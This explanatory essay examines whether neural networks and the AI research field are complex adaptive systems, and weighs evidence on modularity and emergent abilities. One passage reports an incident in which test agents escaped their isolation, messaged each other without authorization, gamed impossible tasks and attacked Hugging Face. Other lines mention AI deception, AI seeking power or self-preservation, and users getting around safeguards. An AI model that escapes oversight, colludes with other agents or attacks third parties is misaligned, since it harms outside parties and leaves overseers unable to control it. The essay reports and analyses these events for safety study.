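# Deep learning and the AI research field as complex adaptive systems

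## The 2022 argument and the ideas it uses

In May 2022 two AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, argued that modern AI systems are complex systems, like economies, ant colonies and the weather. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its collective behavior is hard to infer from the individual parts. Hendrycks and Woodside said the same of the research community that builds AI and the organizations that operate it. They concluded that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should work at the same time on many conditions that each make a bad outcome somewhat less likely, rather than expect one invention or one rule to make AI safe. Some of those conditions are technical, but others, such as researchers' incentives or a company's attitude to risk, look remote from any particular machine.

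The argument takes up the third post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series that Hendrycks and Woodside published between May 9 and June 10, 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the debate about AI risk. They announced six posts and finished five, the last of which was *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a survey of technical research problems. Hendrycks was then in the last year of a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Woodside worked for him. Woodside later explained on LessWrong, where he commented as ThomasW, that he wrote the series partly to state the ideas plainly enough to give people something definite to criticize. The complex-systems argument supports one part of the series, a "sociotechnical" view of safety that treats people and institutions as parts of the system along with the machines.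 Hendrycks and Woodside presented the program as a complement to existing safety research.

### The vocabulary

Hendrycks and Woodside describe complex systems as too interconnected to analyze part by part and too organized for statistical methods that assume independence. A bicycle is not complex in this sense, because a mechanic who understands each part understands the whole. The air in its tires isn't either. It has vastly more parts, but the molecules are so nearly independent that averages are enough to determine the pressure. Rush-hour traffic is complex because each driver reacts to the cars nearby, so studying drivers one at a time misses most of what happens, and simple averaging doesn't work either.

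They then wrote that analyzing the parts cannot give a good explanation of the whole. This claim is too strong, as one reader objected under the post. Epidemiologists can reproduce much of an epidemic's course by calculating contacts and infections day by day, and weather forecasters do much the same with parcels of air. Saying that the whole is "hard to infer" from the parts is safer and is enough to support the argument.

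Four other ideas accompany the first. *Emergence* occurs when a whole shows patterns or behavior that its individual parts do not have. On a crowded highway, for example, a traffic jam can travel backward while every car in it moves forward.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens it. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again and quickly builds to a howl. A thermostat weakens the original effect by switching the heating off when the room gets warm.

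*Nonlinearity* means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. Suppose a cashier can serve 60 customers an hour on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrival and serving times are both random, a customer spends an average of 1/(60 − a) hours in the shop, where a is the number of arrivals per hour. That is two minutes at 30 arrivals and ten minutes at 54, but a full hour at 59, so the last five arrivals add far more time than the 24 before them. The word also covers causes whose effects depend on each other. Fertilizer, for example, does little for a field without water. The 2022 argument relies mostly on interactions of this kind.

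*Self-organization* is order that arises from interactions among parts without a central controller. People who cut across a lawn wear down the grass, the worn strip attracts more walkers, and after a few weeks there is a path that nobody planned.

All of this can happen in a system whose parts never change their behavior, such as the weather, where air obeys the same physics whatever the forecast. In a complex *adaptive* system, the parts change their behavior in response to one another and to their surroundings. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) gives an example in its section *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, which has the same title as the third post of 2022. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors to push them toward marriage, but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had refused him. Bachelors began paying women to say they had refused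 a proposal, which cost less than the tax. No one coordinated this trade, and it could have continued even if some of the men and women had dropped out. The tax failed in these cases because the bachelors changed their behavior in response to it.

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, and deep learning is the practice of building them with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. A program measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the layout, the data and the measure of error, but nobody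 specifies what the weights should end up containing.

### The argument in steps

Hendrycks and Woodside did not number their claims. In order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Deep learning systems are complex systems.
2. The AI research field is a complex system too, and so are the organizations that operate AI.
3. Outcomes in complex systems come from many interacting factors, and there is no root cause to find.
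4. So no single intervention secures safety.
5. So effort should go to many contributing factors, that is, conditions that make an outcome more likely without being enough to produce it alone. These include diffuse factors, which act indirectly and through many paths.
6. So the community should diversify, spreading its effort over several approaches, though each member may specialize.

Hendrycks and Woodside give much more support for calling neural networks complex systems than for calling the research field one. They list seven hallmarks for neural networks. A network spreads its functions redundantly over many parts and has numerous weak, nonlinear connections. It organizes itself, in that the process of reducing error determines its content. Some networks adapt, and some are part of feedback loops, for instance when a program learns by playing against itself. Performance improves in a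 regular way with size, but unplanned abilities also appear as networks grow. For the research field, they offer little more than the remark that it resembles other large structures of people and technology.

Yet most of the practical advice depends on the research field. If neural networks turned out to be simple, the case for better incentives and a larger safety community would hardly change, because those measures act on people. The complexity of the networks supports some modesty about technical guarantees. Hendrycks and Woodside infer from it that nobody will find all the ways a network can fail by inspecting its weights or by theoretical reasoning, and that researchers will learn of many failures only through testing and experience.

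The claim that outcomes have no root cause comes from the study of industrial accidents, but the 2022 argument also supports it with examples from ordinary life. A smoker may never get cancer, and smoking may not be the cause if they do, but quitting is still a good way to avoid cancer. Child mortality falls as countries grow richer, but national income can rarely explain why a particular child survived.

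AI risk lacks the large number of cases that these examples have, as Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge. Nobody can run a randomized trial of the diffuse factors behind an AI catastrophe, and nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that ended humanity. They instead rely on factors that have proved useful in similar settings. This is reasonable, but their choice of factors is only as good as the analogy between AI and older dangerous technologies.

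They argue for "no single intervention" by comparing AI safety with computer security, which is about much more than firewalls. One objection is that parts of computer security have rigorous guarantees, since cryptographers can prove things about their algorithms. ThomasW accepted this point in a comment but gave two replies. Even RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on the assumption that nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers. A proof about an algorithm also doesn't cover how the owner of a secret key keeps it secret.

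The comparison shows that one good component is not enough, but some components could still matter far more than others. Hendrycks and Woodside say that safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits toward risk in an organization or field, is probably one of the most important.

Hendrycks kept the view in the 2024 textbook and sharpened it by distinguishing puzzles, problems and "wicked problems". Drawing up a school timetable without clashes is a puzzle, because all the information is available and logic is enough to solve it. A refrigerator that no longer cools is a problem, because someone has to investigate the fault, but the machine is well understood and a repair should fix it. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, because it has many social and economic causes, and its remedies can only be better or worse than one another and can backfire. When one university campus banned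 single-use water bottles, sales of sugary bottled drinks rose because people kept forgetting their reusable bottles.

The chapter's *Conclusion* calls AI safety a wicked problem, likely to require continuing and coordinated effort. This goes further than the 2022 claim that no single intervention is enough. Under that claim, a combination of interventions might still solve the problem, whereas a wicked problem can probably never be solved for good.

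Hendrycks and Woodside advised working on diffuse factors in response to a habit they saw among their colleagues. Researchers tended to ask how each project would directly reduce the risk, and expected a short chain of events as the answer. Hendrycks and Woodside call the effect of such a chain direct impact. They thought the question was well meant but too narrow, because it excludes anything that works slowly or through other people. The factors they list include regulation, pressure to deliver quickly, rivals with lower standards, the budget and size of safety teams, and the weariness that follows too many false alarms. At the scale of a whole society, they add how well people reason, how seriously they take unlikely disasters, and what sort of person holds power.

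Woodside defended this in an exchange with a reader who wanted to be very skeptical of any intervention whose immediate effects look unpromising. He called that skepticism reasonable in principle but thought people applied it too freely, because second-order effects are often very large. His example was a billionaire who funded AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange to make that possible. Woodside didn't name him, but the description fits Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The example shows that indirect effects can be large, but it isn't evidence that they are reliably good.

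His comparison between AI policy and bans on plastic straws was stronger. Anyone can work out that straws are a tiny part of plastic waste, but he argued that no similar calculation shows policy is a tiny part of AI risk, although policy may well be hard to change.

A research community has a reason to diversify that an individual researcher may not have. A researcher who can master only one subject may do best to pick the approach with the highest expected value. But if every researcher reasons that way and their judgments agree, the whole community pursues a single approach and has no alternative if it fails.

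### What the authors concede

Hendrycks and Woodside say that the looser the connection between a line of research and the danger it is supposed to reduce, the more easily the research can drift toward a substitute goal that no longer matters. They expect this most where the people doing the work never cared much about the original danger, and they fear that researchers who did care may come to adopt the substitute goal too. They therefore want researchers and funders who do care to keep checking that the work stays relevant. They also accept that someone should be able to explain how a project is supposed to help, even if the explanation is long and indirect. This limits some of the freedom that the criticism of direct impact had seemed to allow.

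They also want targeted work, which aims to make particular AI systems safe. Some of it has to start before anyone knows it is needed, because a new ability may appear in a network without warning. They recommend a mixture of broad and targeted efforts, in proportions that depend on how far AI has developed. In 2022 they saw more to gain from broad efforts.

Not every idea deserves support, they write, because some lines of research that are popular in universities and companies may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, even when their proponents claim they do. The fact that many variables interact does not justify spending money on one that has no connection to the problem. But the argument includes no test for identifying the connected variables, so a funder who accepts all six steps must still make most of the decisions about what to support.

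*Complex Systems for AI Safety* says that making AI safe will probably take trial and error, which is a problem if the worst error would be irreversible. Hendrycks and Woodside answered in the 2022 post that catastrophes are avoidable even though failures are inevitable, and that complex systems that work have generally grown out of simpler ones that worked. On that view, researchers should make today's weaker systems safe and scale them up with care. This improves the odds but doesn't remove the problem, because, as Hendrycks and Woodside warned in the same post, a safe small system may not stay safe when new behavior appears as it grows. The textbook section repeats both the advice and the warning.

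### "Complex" and "complex adaptive"

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside used the term "complex systems" rather than "complex adaptive systems". They listed adaptivity as one of seven hallmarks of such systems and associated it with networks that learn a new task from a few examples and networks that keep learning while in use. The sociologist Walter Buckley coined the longer term in 1968, and it became the main term in a 2023 essay by Jacob Steinhardt, in whose laboratory Hendrycks had been a doctoral student. Steinhardt credited Hendrycks with much of the thinking, but focused more narrowly on why a trained network might be hard to control and what its builders could do about it. He wrote little about how to steer a research field.

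Intervening in a complex system may have surprising results. If the system is also adaptive, its parts may work around the intervention, as the Argentine bachelors did. Researchers, companies and funders can clearly do that. It is less clear that anything inside a neural network can, and Steinhardt granted that single neurons, unlike people or firms, are not adaptive agents.

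## Whether a neural network is a complex adaptive system

Hendrycks and Woodside began their argument by claiming that deep learning systems are complex systems. They pointed to functions distributed over many parts, numerous weak nonlinear connections, self-organization and adaptivity. Some of these four hallmarks support the claim much more strongly than others.

### The four hallmarks

A network consists of neurons, small units that each add up their inputs, apply a simple fixed function to the sum and pass the result on. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, which sets how strongly one affects the other. If functions are distributed across many neurons, researchers should not be able to find a single neuron that handles French verbs, and mostly they can't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of attempts to work out how trained networks compute,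 concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, layers or other engineered components.

Hendrycks and Woodside also called the functions redundant, which implies that a network should survive losing some of its parts. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that language models specialized for mathematics and programming still worked after losing up to about 15 to 20 percent of their neurons, but failures increased sharply beyond that threshold. Deleting the roughly 10 percent of neurons most specialized for the task, however, destroyed performance completely. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off just three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion made a large language model useless.

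Such weak points are easier to find in some models than in others. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), a few individual weights proved critical in two OLMo models, while setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in a Qwen model and a Gemma model. That may only mean that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Networks seem to tolerate a fair amount of ordinary damage but almost none in a few critical places, so their functions are spread out, as the hallmark describes, but with less redundancy than it implies.

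Every deep network is nonlinear, which is a hallmark of complex adaptive systems, but this is weak evidence that a network is one, because an income tax with rising rates is nonlinear too. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any constant c, so doubling the input doubles the output. Each connection in a network is linear, since it only multiplies a signal by a weight. The nonlinearity comes from the fixed function inside each neuron. Without that function, engineers could replace any stack of layers with a single layer.

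Whether a neural network self-organizes depends on whether the measure of error counts as a central controller, since engineers choose that measure and training adjusts every weight to reduce it. The case for adaptivity is the weakest of the four, because Hendrycks and Woodside claimed it only for some networks.

### Conditions and products

*Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2020) counts a system as complex if it has all the conditions for complexity and at least one of its products. The conditions are many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback and openness to the environment. The products are nonlinearity, self-organization, robustness of order, nestedness (structures inside structures), robustness of function, adaptive behavior, modularity and memory. The last four occur only in systems that are alive or serve a function, so the universe can be complex without being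 adaptive.

An essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, applied this rule to a network in training. A network easily has enough parts to qualify. A beehive has about 100,000 bees, while large networks already had hundreds of thousands of neurons and up to a trillion adjustable values when the essay appeared. A network also easily qualifies as open. Just as a physical system out of equilibrium takes in energy from outside, a network in training takes in examples and error signals, and it stops learning if the examples stop.

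Disorder is harder to define. The essay interprets it as decentralized control and compares a network to a hive on a hot day, which cools down because each bee reacts to the heat it feels without coordinating with the others. Similarly, the change to each weight depends only on signals at the two neurons it connects. Wiesner and Ladyman instead define disorder as randomness or a lack of correlation. A network meets this definition more directly, because its starting weights are random and training programs usually draw their examples at random.

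Whether a network self-organizes still depends partly on whether its control is decentralized. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, agree that a learning network is essentially a complex system, but they describe the gradient as a property of the whole network. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. Each rate can depend on the current value of every other weight.

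A very small network shows how both descriptions can be true and what feedback means here. It has one input, x, which connects through a weight w to one middle neuron, which connects through a weight v to one output. Leaving out the fixed nonlinear function keeps the arithmetic short, and the output is then v × w × x. If x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 2, the error, output minus right answer, is −1.

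The training program now works backward. It multiplies the error by v, so the backward signal at the middle neuron is 2 × (−1) = −2. The forward signal along w was x = 1. When training minimizes half the squared error, the rule for the weight is

new w = old w − (step size) × (forward signal) × (backward signal).

With a step size of 0.1, w rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and, by the same rule, v rises from 2 to 2.05. The next time the network sees the same example, the output is 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435 and the error is −0.565. The backward signal is now about −1.16, so w rises by 0.116 instead of 0.2. The first change to w altered the output, and therefore the error, which in turn affected the next change to w. This is feedback in Wiesner and Ladyman's sense, in which the way parts interact depends on how they interacted earlier.

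The program needed only the two signals at the ends of the connection to update w. But the backward signal already contained v and the error, and in a large network it sums up the effect of everything between that neuron and the output. Although the calculation is decentralized, all the weights move to reduce the same number, which people chose. Self-organization is therefore a fair description of how a network gets its contents, as long as it's understood that people set the objective.

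The test requires only one product, and nonlinearity is the safest choice. Even in the tiny example, the change to each weight depends on the two weights multiplied together, so the equations of learning are nonlinear even though the neurons are linear. The Alignment Forum essay also claims robustness, which the deletion experiments support only in part. Its evidence for self-organization is that the error levels off and the weights settle during training, and that researchers find similar structures in separate training runs. By this test, a network in training is a complex system.

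Wiesner and Ladyman say that complex systems are always dynamic, though they often produce static order, as the weather produces snowflakes and a beehive produces honeycomb. A finished network, stored as a file of trained weights, is static order of this kind. It becomes part of a dynamic system when a computer runs it. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

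### What the label excludes

The rule excludes a bicycle, which has too few parts, and a sealed box of gas in equilibrium, which takes in nothing from outside. But it admits many other systems, such as a model that predicts house prices by multiplying each of 100,000 facts about a house by a weight and adding up the results. The weights start out random and are corrected a little after each randomly drawn sale. These many weights interact, because each correction depends on the prediction error and therefore on all the other weights. There is also feedback, data come in from outside, and the weights eventually settle. If settling counts as self-organization, as the Alignment Forum essay allows, this model is a complex system too, even though a textbook formula could produce the final weights directly, given enough sales.

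This is a serious objection to putting much weight on the label. The essay raised a version of it, along with the suspicion that "complex system" caught on partly because it attracted research grants. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, had a similar doubt decades earlier. He wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that such different systems "could hardly be expected to have any nontrivial properties in common", although he then looked for some and thought he had found them.

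Wiesner and Ladyman treat complexity as a collection of features that no single number can measure. On this view, knowing which features a system has is more useful than knowing whether it counts as complex. For example, a lesson from ant colonies applies to neural networks only if it depends on features that both have.

Researchers can have more complete access to a neural network than to most natural complex systems. A meteorologist can't measure every parcel of air or rerun last Tuesday with slightly different winds. Researchers who train a network can have every weight, all the data and the exact program, as Stein and Raidl point out, but they often can't foresee what a choice will do. Stein and Raidl cite a case in which a network learned when its random starting weights came from one distribution, but failed to learn when they came from another that differed in a single setting. Full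 access doesn't remove that difficulty, but it lets researchers repeat a run, copy a network or delete part of it, which nobody can do with an economy. Advice drawn from economies may therefore understate what researchers can learn about networks by experiment.

Arguing from the label "complex system" can also be circular. A reader of Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay objected that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly true by definition, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. This objection applies to the definition of a complex system as one whose collective behavior is hard to infer from its parts. Anyone who uses that definition must show that a network's behavior is hard to infer before calling the network complex, so they can't then use the label as evidence of that difficulty. Wiesner and Ladyman's definition avoids the circularity because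 none of its conditions mentions difficulty, but a system that meets those conditions isn't necessarily hard to understand or control, as the house prices show. On both definitions, evidence that networks are hard to understand or control has to come from experiments on networks.

### Complex systems that come apart

Simon's account of complexity is the best reason to doubt the 2022 claim that analyzing the parts cannot explain the whole. He defined a complex system roughly as many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. He also described a kind of complex system that people can study in pieces, the *nearly decomposable* system, in which parts interact strongly within their own group and weakly, though not negligibly, with parts of other groups.

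Simon's example is a building with perfect outer insulation. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose two rooms of equal size have two cubicles each, at 24 and 16 degrees in the first room and 12 and 8 in the second. After a few hours the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. After several days both are at 15. Each room can be studied as if the other did not exist for the first few hours, and one thermometer per room is enough for the following days. More generally, each group of parts behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through totals or averages.

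So a system can be complex and still be analyzed by parts. Wiesner and Ladyman include modularity among the products of complexity. Whether neural networks are nearly decomposable is an empirical question, and Simon's main reason for expecting such systems doesn't apply to them. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those, and so on, so he loses only a little work. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon argued that evolution likewise favors systems with stable intermediate forms. But training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and a program can save them before an interruption, so nothing similar pushes a network toward separate units.

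Some networks still have separable parts, but these lie along combinations of neurons rather than in single neurons, where people first looked for them. Suppose one neuron carries the sum of two quantities, A + B, and another carries the difference, A − B. Damage to either neuron affects both quantities. Yet A and B are separate, because adding the two signals gives 2A and subtracting the second from the first gives 2B. Mathematicians call a set of such combinations a subspace.

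Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for subspaces of this kind. They trained small networks on 11 cognitive tasks and focused on two that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a signal, and judging which of two signals is stronger. They tested whether removing one subspace would damage one task and spare the other, and whether removing a different subspace would do the reverse. In one type of network, the score for this separation was 0.00 when they removed sets of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed rotations, which can turn A + B and A − B back into A and B, and to 0.47 when they allowed a wider class of linear transformations. Another type, whose neurons use a different fixed function, already scored 0.59 when they removed sets of neurons.

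Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models, where they checked which images or sentences lay closest together in each subspace. This is evidence against the idea that networks are too entangled to take apart, but it falls well short of near-decomposability, because the method separates two functions chosen in advance and leaves the rest of the network as a remainder. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a problem with checking a network module by module. A decomposition can preserve average performance and still change the network's answers near the boundary between two answers, and errors in those borderline cases could matter a great deal for safety.

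The walls in Simon's building are also fixed. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, calls Simon's account significantly incomplete because he never incorporated the assumptions of the later theory of complex adaptive systems. If the parts of a system learn, they may form new connections, and a way of dividing the system that once worked may stop working.

### Parts that adapt

Much of that later theory comes from the computer scientist John Holland. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, defined these systems as having large numbers of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. The agents act at the same time and send each other signals. Each follows conditional rules of the form "if this signal is present, do that". Groups of rules combine into reusable blocks, so modularity appears here too. The agents also change over time, usually in ways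 that improve their performance. To do so, they have to work out which earlier actions contributed to a later success and find better rules to replace bad ones.

A network in training comes close to this. Its neurons work in parallel, respond to signals and change with experience, and backward signals assign the credit. Having small, simple parts doesn't disqualify it, since Holland (1993) counted the central nervous system among his examples. But the agents in Holland's 2006 model have their own needs, represented as reservoirs that slowly empty, and an agent does well if it keeps them full. An artificial neuron has no such needs, and its weights change to reduce the error of the whole network. The Argentine bachelors could defeat the tax because they wanted something different from the government, but nothing in the training procedure gives a single neuron its own goal.

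A network whose weights are frozen is even less adaptive. It responds to its input, as a thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rules stay the same. The learning from a few examples that Hendrycks and Woodside mention does change how the network as a whole behaves within one conversation, but the weights stay fixed and the effect disappears when the examples are gone.

A model with fixed weights can be part of a system that adapts if it has a memory. Suppose a program saves notes from each conversation and includes them in later ones. The model's neurons don't adapt, but the notes can make its behavior quite different after six months. Users meanwhile learn which requests work, so the system that adapts includes them as well as the model and its notes.

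Steinhardt conceded that neurons are not adaptive agents, but he gave two replies. One was that agents might form at a level between the neuron and the network. He compared this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of a person's brain seems to keep a compulsion going and produces reasons for not giving it up. This conjecture may be right, but he gave no example from a network. The subspaces that Saha and colleagues found are separable, but that does not show that they act to preserve themselves.

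His other reply was that networks operate among people, companies and other AI systems, which do adapt. For instance, users search for prompts that get around a safeguard. An AI writing assistant can also make one style of prose easier to produce, so the style spreads and the new texts become training data for later models. This reply is much stronger, but it changes which system is being called complex and adaptive. That system is now the network together with its surroundings, and the network may be one of its parts.

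The clearest case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model takes a long series of actions toward a goal. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate without authorization and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

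Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as specified, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. At first they mostly asked each other questions, but within a few days they had divided the work into several large projects. One agent sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When Wijk and colleagues followed 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming shared resources and for telling others to stop, but these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

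Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on their assigned task, because the results would help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. When a promising route into Hugging Face appeared, hundreds of agents left other projects to pursue it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active in that period quickly joined the effort.

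The group of agents fits Holland's definition far better than anything inside a single network does. The agents sent signals, acted on conditions, took on roles and changed their behavior in response to each other and to results. About 95 percent of them were copies of one model, so their different roles must have come largely from different tasks and histories. A test of this kind does not normally change a model's weights, so agents can adapt even while their weights stay fixed. Someone who examined one copy working alone would have missed most of what the group did.

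It is less certain how much of the order arose by itself. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which may explain some of the cooperation. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, including copies of a model that had taken part. They warned that the AI-written summaries may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

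## Whether larger networks behave in ways that cannot be foreseen

Hendrycks and Woodside claimed that the study of complex systems can predict problems with AI as well as explain them. Most of the predictions in their 2022 post came from *The Systems Bible*, pediatrician John Gall's half-serious book of rules about how systems go wrong, first published in 1975. Two of its rules concern how much anyone can foresee.

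One claim about complex systems is that a large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore expected bigger networks to gain abilities that smaller versions lacked altogether. One of their examples was deception, which is a poor strategy for a weak system but may be a good one for a system that can get away with it. Another claim is that people cannot ordinarily tell from a complex system's structure how it will fail.

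The post also drew lessons from the five rules below. The one about human reliability comes from the engineer Tom Gilb.

| Rule | What Hendrycks and Woodside took it to imply for AI |
|---|---|
| A system develops goals of its own as soon as it exists. | An AI system may come to seek self-preservation or power. |
| The goals of a system's parts come first. | A network may end up pursuing a different objective from the one its builders set. |
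| People discover the crucial variables by accident. | Breakthroughs come from tinkering more than from theory. |
| A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. | Human supervision may be too slow and error-prone, so other AI systems may have to help. |
| A complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked. | Researchers should make today's simpler systems safe first. |

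Rules like these are hard to test. Any difference between a large network and a small one would satisfy the rule about size, so the rule is informative only if the differences are big and nobody could have predicted them from smaller networks.

### Sudden abilities

A few weeks after the post, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On some tasks, scores stayed close to random guessing while compute grew by several powers of ten, and then rose steeply.

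Adding three-digit numbers became a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights solved 1 percent of the problems and one with 13 billion solved 8 percent, but one with 175 billion solved 80 percent.

Experts also misjudged what size alone could do. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's later model PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, did better than guessing without such a change.

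In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarizes their argument that all-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth improvement look like a leap. When the three replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that some real jumps might remain.

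The addition scores show how this can happen. Suppose every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only fully correct answers count, the average score is p³. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent then correspond to values of p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The score rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size at first and about 19 later, which looks like a takeoff. But accuracy on single digits rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and about 13 later, so by that measure progress is slowing down.

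Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this problem themselves. For six of their tasks, they checked the probability that models gave to the right answer and found it already rising in small models whose scores were still close to guessing. But they pointed out that jumps also occur in classification tasks, where no answer can be partly correct. They also could not predict from this hidden improvement the model size at which scores would start to rise sharply.

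The dispute matters less for safety than its intensity suggests. The jump is real in practice even if some underlying quantity improves smoothly, because a sum with only two correct digits is of little use and an attack program that almost works does no damage. A smooth underlying quantity is still valuable, because a forecaster can measure it in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. But the forecaster has to choose the task beforehand and know which partial successes lead to full success. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knew the full range of tasks their models could already do.

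The size at which an ability appears can also change. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same ability from smaller models of a different design. If a regulator treats every model below a certain size as harmless, later research could therefore make that threshold too high.

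### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues think this debate uses the wrong idea of emergence. On their account, a system has an emergent property when a shorter description, using a few large-scale quantities, predicts its behavior without tracking its parts. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as its pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, and a jump isn't enough to establish it. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last line, but that doesn't make the result emergent.

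This nearly reverses the role that emergence has in the 2022 argument. Hendrycks and Woodside treated it as a reason to expect surprises. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence is what makes a large system manageable, since without it people could understand water or an economy only by tracking every particle or person. They say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

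- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organization that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organization allows a new description.
- Compression: the system builds shortened representations internally and uses them to work better.
- Novel bases: the system finds a set of basic elements, like an alphabet, in which it can encode regularities.
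- Generalization: what the system learned from one task also works on different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of emergent order. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure because of the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and no one designed or trained the atoms to do this. They call such cases "knowledge-out", because complex behavior comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take much of their structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model separately, using an enormous amount of human writing, so a new ability may simply be a product of training. To show emergence in such a system, researchers have to look inside it for a simpler organization that explains the ability.

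Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence from language models suggestive but incomplete by this standard. In one of their cases, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves, which looks like compression. Another group concluded that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. Krakauer and colleagues find a study of image networks more persuasive, because the statistical pattern of the weights changed in kind at the same point in training as the networks' performance.

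In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models had emergent capabilities at best, and that their intelligence was unproven. They compared the models to calculators, which have long beaten people at arithmetic without being intelligent. That comparison is now a poor guide to what models can do. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as solving many problems with few ideas and little effort, and a test that records only whether a model finished can't show whether it meets that definition.

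Hong and Hong looked for a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing, in a network small enough to follow throughout its training. The network had 3.6 million weights and learned to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They trained it five times from different random starts and had it generate 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. The error fell smoothly, but between about steps 230 and 250 of 600, several other measurements shifted together. The average length of the correct words rose quickly from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. Whole words such as "you" replaced fragments such as "yo".

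Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. For correct words the ratio started near 1 and ended well below it, while for incorrect words it started low and ended near 1. They took this reversal as evidence of a deep reorganization, but it would also occur if each word were correct with probability q, independently of the others. The ratio would then be 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones, so the first would fall and the second would rise as correct words went from rare to common, however gradually that happened.

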